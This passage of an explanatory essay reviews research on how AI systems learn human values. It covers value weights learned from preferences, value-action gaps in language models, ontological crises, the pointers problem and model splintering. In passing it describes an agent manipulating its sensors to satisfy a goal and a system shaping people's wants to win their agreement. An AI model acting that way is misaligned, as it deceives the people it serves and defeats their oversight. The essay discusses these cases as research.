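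Many scores fit the same ordering, and the choice between them matters once we add weights. We can adapt an example from the supplement to the 2025 paper to three trains. The express is the fastest and most expensive, the slow train is the slowest and cheapest, and the middle train is between them in both speed and price. The express scores (1, 0) for speed and cheapness, and the slow train scores (0, 1). Suppose a passenger likes the express best and the middle train least.

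If the middle train scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this preference, with totals of 0.6 for the express, 0.4 for the slow train and 0.3 for the middle one. If it scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights can reproduce it, because the express beats the slow train only if speed has the larger weight, and the slow train beats the middle one only if cheapness does. Yet both versions rank the trains the same way by speed and by cheapness. The program therefore has to learn the scores and the weights together, and a statement like "this person gives speed a weight of 0.6" means little without the scores that go with it.

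*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by also collecting judgements of how much better one option is than the other. If these judgements are exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the histories in the data, their learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any weighted ranking. The paper suggests that people could instead rate each history on a scale, which would give only approximate judgements.

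### The learning procedure

For sequences of actions, the 2026 paper on societies learns three things:

1. **A reward vector.** A neural network gives every pair of a state and an action one score per value, and these scores add up along a history.
2. **Clusters of people.** The program starts with several sets of weights and assigns each person to the set that best predicts their overall preferences. It then adjusts the weights and the reward vector to fit the answers better, and repeats both steps. If the coherence for a value falls below the best level so far, the penalty for errors about that value goes up, so the program can't sacrifice the grounding to predict overall preferences. Occasional random changes to the groups help it get out of dead ends.
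3. **One policy per cluster.** A reinforcement learning program learns how to act for any set of weights. Inserting a cluster's weights gives the policy for that cluster.

While the agent learns to act, the program keeps asking people about the histories that the agent produces. This makes the reward vector more accurate where it matters, but it takes a very large number of questions. In each of the 400 rounds of the firefighter experiment described below, the program asks 11 of 15 simulated people about 300 pairs each. That comes to 88,000 pairs per person, with three questions per pair: one about each of two values and one about the overall preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

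### Train passengers

The only human data in the three papers are the choices of 388 train passengers in Switzerland. Each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and *headway*, the time between one train and the next.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined comfort themselves instead of asking the passengers, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where a route was better in only one respect, they didn't constrain how the program scored comfort.

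| Method | Choices that fit the model | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No named values | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower |
| One group, with little pressure to respect the values | 89.5% | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Three groups | 84.5% | 1 |
| One group | 80.7% | 1 |
| One group, grounding first and weights afterwards | 75.0% | 1 |

With three groups and full coherence, the model explains about 12 percentage points fewer choices than one that ignores the named values. The gap shrinks if the program can use more groups. It may also be exaggerated, because every passenger saw different pairs of routes, so a flexible model could have memorised some of the answers. The last two rows show that learning the scores and the weights together helps.

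With a single group, the program gave comfort a weight of 0.99. It seems unlikely that Swiss passengers care almost only about comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program exploited the 28% of cases in which it could score comfort freely. In the other cases, the data fixed which route was more comfortable but not by how much, so the program had some freedom there too. Since the network also received prices and travel times as inputs, its comfort score may also reflect whatever the other two values failed to explain, and a coherence of 1 doesn't rule this out.

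When the program sorted passengers into three groups, about 262 cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. The program wasn't given people's reasons for travelling, but business travellers made up 23% of the time group and 9% of all passengers. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of all passengers. The result for shoppers is less convincing than the one for business travellers because it rests on about six people, where we would expect three if shoppers were spread evenly across the groups.

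This is the best evidence in the three papers that the learned weights are meaningful. But the purpose of a trip is part of its context, and the same person may travel for work on Monday and go shopping on Saturday. The data contain only one purpose per passenger, so the three apparent groups of people could partly be three contexts.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The other experiments use simulated people whose groundings and weights the researchers chose in advance. In the firefighter simulation, *professionalism* means following good practice, and *proximity* means putting saving lives above everything else. In the road simulation, drivers crossing part of Shanghai care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

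*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies one agent at a time. For the firefighters, the program learned groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value, and these ranked at least 98.7% of new pairs of histories correctly. For the roads, it learned from 7,000 comparisons per value, and the groundings ranked 100% of new pairs correctly. The roads were easy because each value was identical to one of the program's input features, such as fuel consumption.

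The program then inferred agents' weights from their behaviour. It recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. On the roads, it reproduced the drivers' routes but not always their weights. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes.

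High accuracy also doesn't show that a grounding makes sense. According to the paper, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighters know little about the building. But the printed formula for the professionalism of an evacuation is

1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge

where knowledge is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is poor. At a fire intensity of 2, evacuating scores 0.6 with poor knowledge and 0.5 with good knowledge, which is the wrong way round. A program that learns from this formula gets a better score for reproducing the mistake.

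*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* tests the full procedure on 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights and 28 drivers with 14 sets. The drivers cross a simpler grid of roads, and their values are achievement, safety and comfort. The paper compares the procedure with an existing method that doesn't learn clusters and with the same team's 2025 method, which collects no further judgements once training has begun. In the table, coherence is averaged over the values, and loss is the largest amount by which the clusters' policies fall short of the best known ones.

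| | Representativeness | Coherence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: new method | 0.968 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Firefighters: existing method | 0.922 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters: 2025 method | 0.915 | 0.86 | 46.65 |
| Drivers: new method | 0.908 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| Drivers: existing method | 0.890 | 0.76 | 1.78 |
| Drivers: 2025 method | 0.771 | 0.70 | 18.56 |

The existing method and the 2025 method predicted the firefighters' answers almost equally well, but the 2025 method led to far worse behaviour. A reward vector can rank most pairs of histories correctly and still greatly overrate a few histories, and an agent that maximises reward tends to produce those few. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will behave with a learned grounding.

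### Consensus and weights

The model allows each person to have their own grounding but assumes that one shared grounding comes close to all of them. None of the experiments tests this assumption, because the simulated people all share a grounding by design and the researchers applied the same definition of comfort to every passenger.

High coherence can also hide a minority who understand a value differently. Suppose that in a community of 100, 90 people take fairness to mean a balance of give and take, and ten take it to mean an even division of work. If the two meanings conflict on half the pairs, a grounding that follows the majority still has a coherence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

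The model can then be wrong about what those ten value. Someone who cares only about an even division of work will often choose options that count as unfair under the shared grounding. The program can't assign this person a separate grounding for fairness, so it gives fairness a lower weight, even though fairness is all they care about. Researchers could detect this by reporting coherence for each person separately, since they have everyone's answers about each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning groundings for individual agents as future work.

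Linear weighting adds a restriction beyond the limits of additive rewards discussed earlier. Suppose the middle train scores 0.4 for both speed and cheapness. Its total is then 0.4 whatever the weights are, while either the express or the slow train always gets at least 0.5, so no weights can represent a passenger who likes the middle train best. The simulated societies contain no such passengers because the researchers created everyone from a set of weights.

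The train data do include real preferences, and the weighted model explains 84.5% of the choices in them. We can't attribute all of the remaining errors to the weighting, because the passengers may have meant something else by comfort or cared about something that isn't on the list.

### Moving a grounding to another domain

Comfort appears in all three papers, and it has a different grounding in each:

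- On trains, it means fewer changes and a shorter headway.
- On the roads of Shanghai, it is higher on residential streets than on main roads.
- On the simpler grid of roads, it means avoiding bumps.

A grounding learned from train journeys takes headways and changes as its input, so it can't score a road. Even if two domains share their features, a good fit in one doesn't guarantee a good fit in the other. For example, the driver whose weights the program got wrong might face two equally comfortable routes in a city where saving time and saving fuel no longer go together. One route saves four units of fuel and the other saves one unit of time. The driver gives fuel no weight and would take the faster route, but the inferred weights give the fuel-saving route a higher score, 4 × 0.148 = 0.59 against 0.45. A grounding can go wrong in the same way if every comfortable train in the examples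 is also expensive, because a program can then predict comfort from the price.

Within a domain, a grounding can be guaranteed to be learnable from comparisons, but only under strong conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's score is a weighted sum of p features, exact comparisons between p + 1 well-chosen histories are enough to determine the score of every history. For the Shanghai roads, which have three features, four histories are enough. But the proof assumes that the same formula holds for all histories, so it leaves open whether the formula still holds in a new domain, which is what we want to know.

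A transfer test could use trains and long-distance buses, since travel time, price, changes and time between departures describe both. Researchers would show the same passengers pairs of train journeys and pairs of bus journeys, and ask which journey in each pair is more comfortable and which they prefer overall. A program would learn comfort from the answers about trains, then predict the answers about buses without further training. To interpret the result, researchers would also need to know how accurately a program trained on buses predicts those answers, and how often people give the same answer when asked twice. If the grounding learned from trains predicts 70% of the answers about buses and one learned from buses predicts 90%, the transfer lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

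Both kinds of question are necessary. If the program predicts comfort correctly on buses but gets the overall preferences wrong, the passengers' priorities have changed. If it gets comfort wrong, either comfort has a different grounding on buses or the program learned the wrong one on trains. Researchers can tell these two explanations apart by including train journeys that break the usual patterns, such as cheap and comfortable ones.

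None of the three papers includes such a test. Their plans for future work mostly concern value weights that change with context. For example, a driver might usually put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. Priorities could then vary from place to place while each value's grounding stayed the same.

### Do language models apply a value consistently?

A language model can judge fairness or comfort in almost any domain without separate training, which might solve the problem of transfer. Several studies test whether models act on the values they state. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The tested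 models first stated how far they agreed with the value in that scenario, then chose between the two actions in a separate task.

Shen and colleagues used an F1 score to measure the match between statements and choices, with 1 meaning that they always agree. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179. GPT-4o-mini scored higher for the United States (0.67) than for the Philippines (0.47).

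These scores make the conflicts look more common than they were. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. An F1 score ignores cases in which both answers are negative, and Shen and colleagues appear to have counted agreement with a value as the negative answer, although agreement was more common. Some of the conflicts may also come from errors in the test, since people with a relevant cultural background judged only 88% of the 90 actions they checked to be correct. The tested models are also old now.

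*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten language models with 47 people. Both groups filled in a questionnaire about Schwartz's values and then made choices in realistic dilemmas. The correlation between the questionnaire and the choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found, using 4,941 scenarios, that the gap between values and behaviour persists even when models reason explicitly before they respond.

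A gap of this kind doesn't show that a model's grounding has changed. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value in the context of health in Nigeria but then chose the action that expresses it. One such action is choosing a family's health care provider and making sure everyone follows one's recommendations. Someone could do that for the family's health and still agree that it is an exercise of power.

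*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) comes closer to separating rankings from weights. It analyses over 1.2 million pairwise choices made by five models in five deployment contexts. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across contexts, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by large factors. A model can therefore seem consistent if we look only at its ranking, even though its trade-offs depend heavily on the context.

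To test groundings, we would have to ask models which of two actions serves a given value better. A related test in *VALCON* (2026) checks whether a model keeps to an intended value both when it writes a text and when it later judges one without the earlier context. But a model that always treated fairness as a balance of give and take would be consistent and still wrong about the community that supports older people, and we could learn that only from the members' own answers.

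## When is a changed grounding still the same value?

If a value is nothing more than an ordering, a new ordering is a new value. Suppose Rosa, Tess and Uma use uHelp, the app for everyday help, for two weeks:

| | Rosa | Tess | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | asks 3 times, helps 3 times | asks 2 times, helps 2 times | asks once, helps once |
| Week 2 | asks 4 times, helps 2 times | asks once, helps 2 times | asks once, helps 2 times |

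Week 1 is fairer if fairness means a balance of give and take, as it originally did for the single mothers, and week 2 is fairer if it means an even division of work, as it does for the community that supports older people. On a strict reading, the two communities have different values with the same name. Anyone who thinks that both care about fairness has to explain what stays the same when the ordering of the weeks changes.

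Suppose the single mothers have decided that fairness comes before convenience. If the grounding of fairness changes but the value stays the same, that decision plausibly carries over, but if the new grounding expresses a new value, someone has to ask them again. Osman and d'Inverno treat the two meanings of fairness as versions of one value, but they call the values of firefighters in Costa Rica categorically different from those of firefighters in Catalonia.

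### One ordering over richer situations

We could try to keep a single ordering by describing the situations more fully. Instead of ranking weeks, we rank pairs of a community and a week. If ≽꜀ is the ordering in context c, the combined ordering is

(c, x) ≽ (c, y) if and only if x ≽꜀ y.

We can also recover each ≽꜀ by holding c fixed, so the two descriptions are equivalent for every choice within a context. (To be complete, the combined ordering must also compare pairs from different contexts. But nobody chooses between a week among the single mothers and a week in the other community, so we can fill in those comparisons however we like, as long as the result is transitive.)

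This construction always works, so it can't show that a value has stayed the same. For example, we could combine fairness on weekdays with loudness at weekends and get an equally good ordering.

The combined ordering also gives no help in a new context. If a house of students starts using uHelp, they might rank week 1 higher, rank week 2 higher or consider the weeks equally fair. The ordering so far is compatible with all three. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about listing comparisons between whole histories of the universe. Such a list would take up enormous space and still give little or no guidance in new situations. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx) calls predicting someone's other values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*.

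The combined ordering becomes more useful if it follows a rule. For example, we could record how much each member can help and let fairness depend on that in the same way everywhere. The rule would then cover the students too, but we would need a reason from outside the ordering to expect it to hold for them.

### Purpose, position and endorsement

A shared purpose could supply that reason. Osman and d'Inverno report that the single mothers objected to greedy members, and one purpose that fits both communities is to prevent people from taking advantage of others' willingness to help. A single mother who only asks for help takes advantage of it, as does a volunteer who leaves all the work to others, but an older person who can't help does not. This purpose also suggests an answer for the students, since a student with a broken leg can ask for help every day without taking advantage of anyone.

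The purpose has to be narrow enough to rule out some groundings. "Keeping the community running" would also fit both groundings, but under that purpose it would be fair to give the most help to whichever member threatens to leave. Sharing a purpose also isn't enough to make two groundings the same value. People may value honesty because it enables trust, but punctuality also enables trust and isn't a form of honesty.

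Osman and d'Inverno answer differently, identifying a value by its place in a hierarchy. Both meanings are below the node "fairness" in every community's version of their taxonomy, so the value stays the same by construction. They acknowledge that their taxonomies evolve and so depart somewhat from the psychologists' view that values transcend situations.

The hierarchy is a good record of what people consider versions of fairness, but it doesn't justify the classification. An engineer could draw an arrow from "fairness" to "loudness" without breaking any formal rule. Whether a value counts as the same also depends on how abstractly we describe it. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, discuss car design, where the safety of bystanders can count alongside that of the occupants. We can call bystander safety a new value or a new specification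 of the more abstract value of safety.

The people concerned could also decide whether a value is still the same. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that someone would endorse after reflection from those that result from outside pressure or manipulation. That is a good test of whether a change is legitimate, but it doesn't show whether the value is the same, because people can also endorse giving up one value for another. For that, we would have to ask each community about the other's situation. The supporters of older people might agree that a balance of give and take is fair among single mothers, even though it would be unfair in their own community. If the agreement were mutual, the two communities would share a value with two groundings, but if each thought the other was being unfair, they would disagree about fairness itself.

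The single mothers later decided to add an even division of work to their own standard. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because it doesn't show what they thought about the older people.

Agreement is also less informative if someone has influenced the members to agree. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction and don't merely reveal them, and warns that a system could achieve compliance by shaping what people want. If messages in the app had praised even workloads for months, we could learn little from the members' approval of them. Asking the members is still a useful check, because a modeller could otherwise invent the shared purpose after the fact.

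### What an ordering leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that we should not look to preferences to find out what a value is. "Preference" is a *thin* concept, because it means only that one option is better than another in some sense. Health, humour and beauty are *thick* concepts, which describe something as well as evaluate it. People construct their preferences from thick concepts, so we need to know those concepts to predict which preferences people would endorse in a new situation.

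Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a list of observable features can replace a thick concept. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, we have to estimate what the other person is trying to do and then assess whether the action contributes to it. This procedure can pick out very different features in different situations.

If a value is a procedure, two groundings belong to the same value when one procedure produces both from the facts about each community. For fairness, the procedure could be to work out what members may reasonably expect of each other and check whether everyone does it. This gives the right result for both communities, but only because "reasonably expect" covers most of what they disagree about. The procedure would have to include a way to work out those expectations before it could rank anything for the students.

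*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value differently, by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Suppose you are looking for a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a good conversation. Only intimacy reflects a value, because it is part of what you care about in the friendship.

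On this account, a single word often covers several values, and its groundings differ because those values differ. Klingefjord and colleagues divide honesty into at least three values. One person attends to the strength of the evidence for a claim, another to how a listener might misinterpret it, and a third to whether the words feel authentic. Fairness in uHelp would probably be two values, since checking whether someone takes without giving is different from checking how the work is spread.

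Klingefjord and colleagues then connect values by asking which is *wiser* in a given context. Value A is wiser than value B for someone who no longer needs B after learning to choose by A. This may be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it against other concerns. The single mothers kept both meanings of fairness, so neither is wiser than the other for them. But comparing a member's requests with her offers is wiser than comparing her requests with how often others choose her to help, because they no longer need the second comparison once they have the first.

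To test their approach, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot interviewed them about what an AI system should consider when answering one of three questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. It turned their answers into *values cards*, which list what to attend to. The participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The result was a network of 85 values with 100 connections, each supported by a majority.

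Most participants felt well represented (89.1%) and considered the final network fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest (89%). However, GPT-4 wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method susceptible to the model's biases.

In a test of whether values generalise, participants saw cards from their own scenario and from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply in their own. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. This suggests that the cards aren't tied to one scenario. However, a program had already chosen the cards most similar to each participant's own value, so cards that obviously didn't fit may never have appeared.

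### Replies from defenders of orderings

Edelman and colleagues develop these criticisms. When someone puts their career before their relationships, a preference model can't show whether the reason was ambition or social pressure. If two groups disagree about free speech and content moderation, the model records their opposite rankings but not their arguments, so a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

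The first criticism is strongest against overall preferences that researchers infer from behaviour, and much weaker against an ordering for a single value. Someone who scrolls through an app for hours reveals a preference for scrolling, but can still answer "no" when asked whether the app brings them closer to their friends.

Defenders of orderings can also add reasons in a separate layer, as some logicians do. Edelman and colleagues object that preference models can't represent reasons without impractically large sets of states, but a separate layer doesn't require more states, because the reasons explain the ordering instead of being ranked by it. Defenders who reply this way still concede part of the argument. If two orderings belong to the same value because of the reasons behind them, the value is more than its ordering.

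The critics still need orderings. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model of decisions, a person first evaluates the options by each concept, then combines the evaluations as far as possible and finally decides. The first stage produces a score or ranking for each concept, as an ordering for a single value does. A values card doesn't always determine a choice. Under one card for honesty, a speaker attends both to precise wording and to openings for the other person to contribute. If one answer is more precise and another leaves more room for a reply, the speaker still has to rank them.

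Writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough to replace orderings. Edelman and colleagues note that "be helpful" doesn't determine whether an AI system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose *thick models of value*, which would represent how values are justified and related to each other, but they say this approach is still mostly theoretical.

### When the description of the world changes

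So far, both communities could rank the same weeks, but the problem is harder when the items being ranked change. According to the agent foundations wiki page *Values*, an agent's values have to be specified in terms of its model of the world, and some changes to that model may leave no sensible way to update those values.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal is no longer defined. We could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, which doesn't change. But de Blanc rejects this because we care about the room itself, and the agent could manipulate its sensors.

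De Blanc's alternative is to translate the new states into the old ones. Let U be the agent's utility function over the old states, and let φ give, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state s is then the expected utility of its translation:

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations that make the two models predict the same things. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state. With 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one and ψ for a translation from old to new, the method minimises

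Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The term ψT₀ˣφ, for example, translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the action there and translates the result back. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The accompanying text describes the correct version.)

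In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| New place | Corresponding old place |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
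| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as we would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places in the original corridor, the fourth of the five places in the new one would get 1 and the middle place would get about 0.5.

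This is a precise account of how a value can stay the same under a new description, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. The method also relies entirely on predictions. Suppose the home-care robot's model includes two kinds of patient who swallow a pill when the robot offers it. Some are willing, and others have just given up arguing. If the two are equally likely and the difference doesn't affect anything the robot can later sense or do, a translation that swaps them fits as well as the correct one, even though it reverses the ranking by autonomy.

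### The pointers problem

Whether the patient is willing is a *latent variable*, which a person infers from what they observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that most of what people value consists of latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. They also care about strangers whose happiness they can never check. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

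The things people value sometimes correspond to nothing in the world. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, but a helpful AI system can't make ghosts happy if there are none. The concept of a tree is easier to translate between models of the world. Examining one tree helps us predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

Asking people to rank possible worlds doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of different worlds. They rank worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world. People before modern science,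 for example, had no concept of genetic engineering.

An AI system that uses people's model of the world inherits their mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the things they value may no longer be defined. Replacing the utility function with a partial order doesn't help, because the order still ranks situations described in people's own terms.

### Model splintering

A new model can also offer too many translations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, calls it *model splintering* when the concepts behind a goal or reward break down. One of his examples is the ether, which physicists stopped believing in.

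*Technical model refinement formalism* represents a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A more detailed model may add features or environments. On Armstrong's account, a reward splinters if it has no natural extension to the new model, or if it has several that disagree about cases that can occur.

Suppose, for example, that at first everyone who offers help in uHelp gets chosen, so the app records only who "helps". Later, some members offer repeatedly but nobody chooses them. "Helps" has now split into "offers" and "is chosen", and either feature alone reproduces all the earlier rankings. But if a member who has offered ten times without being chosen asks for a favour, she looks generous if the app counts offers and greedy if it counts only the times she was chosen.

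The single mothers' purpose can settle this question, which the old ordering leaves open. They wanted to exclude people who ask and never offer, so counting offers better continues what they valued. Their purpose also helps with the next split, between sincere offers and offers people make only because they expect to be turned down. Counting only the sincere ones fits that purpose better, although the app can't observe sincerity.

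Some new features cause no problems. If the app starts recording the colour of people's profile pictures, we can ignore it. Technically, we could also extend the old ordering by counting everyone's offers except Rosa's from now on. Armstrong's definition excludes extensions like this last one by requiring them to be natural, which roughly means simple, but it doesn't specify how to measure simplicity. This is a serious gap because which extensions look simple depends on the features we start with.

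When several natural extensions disagree, Armstrong recommends that an AI system become more cautious or ask people what they want. Asking works well if people already know the answer, but they may not. Honour once covered integrity, reputation, chastity and the privileges of birth, and as society changed, these no longer went together. Someone who had always lived by honour might have had no settled view about which to keep. Their answer would then be a new decision about what to value, even if they still called it honour.
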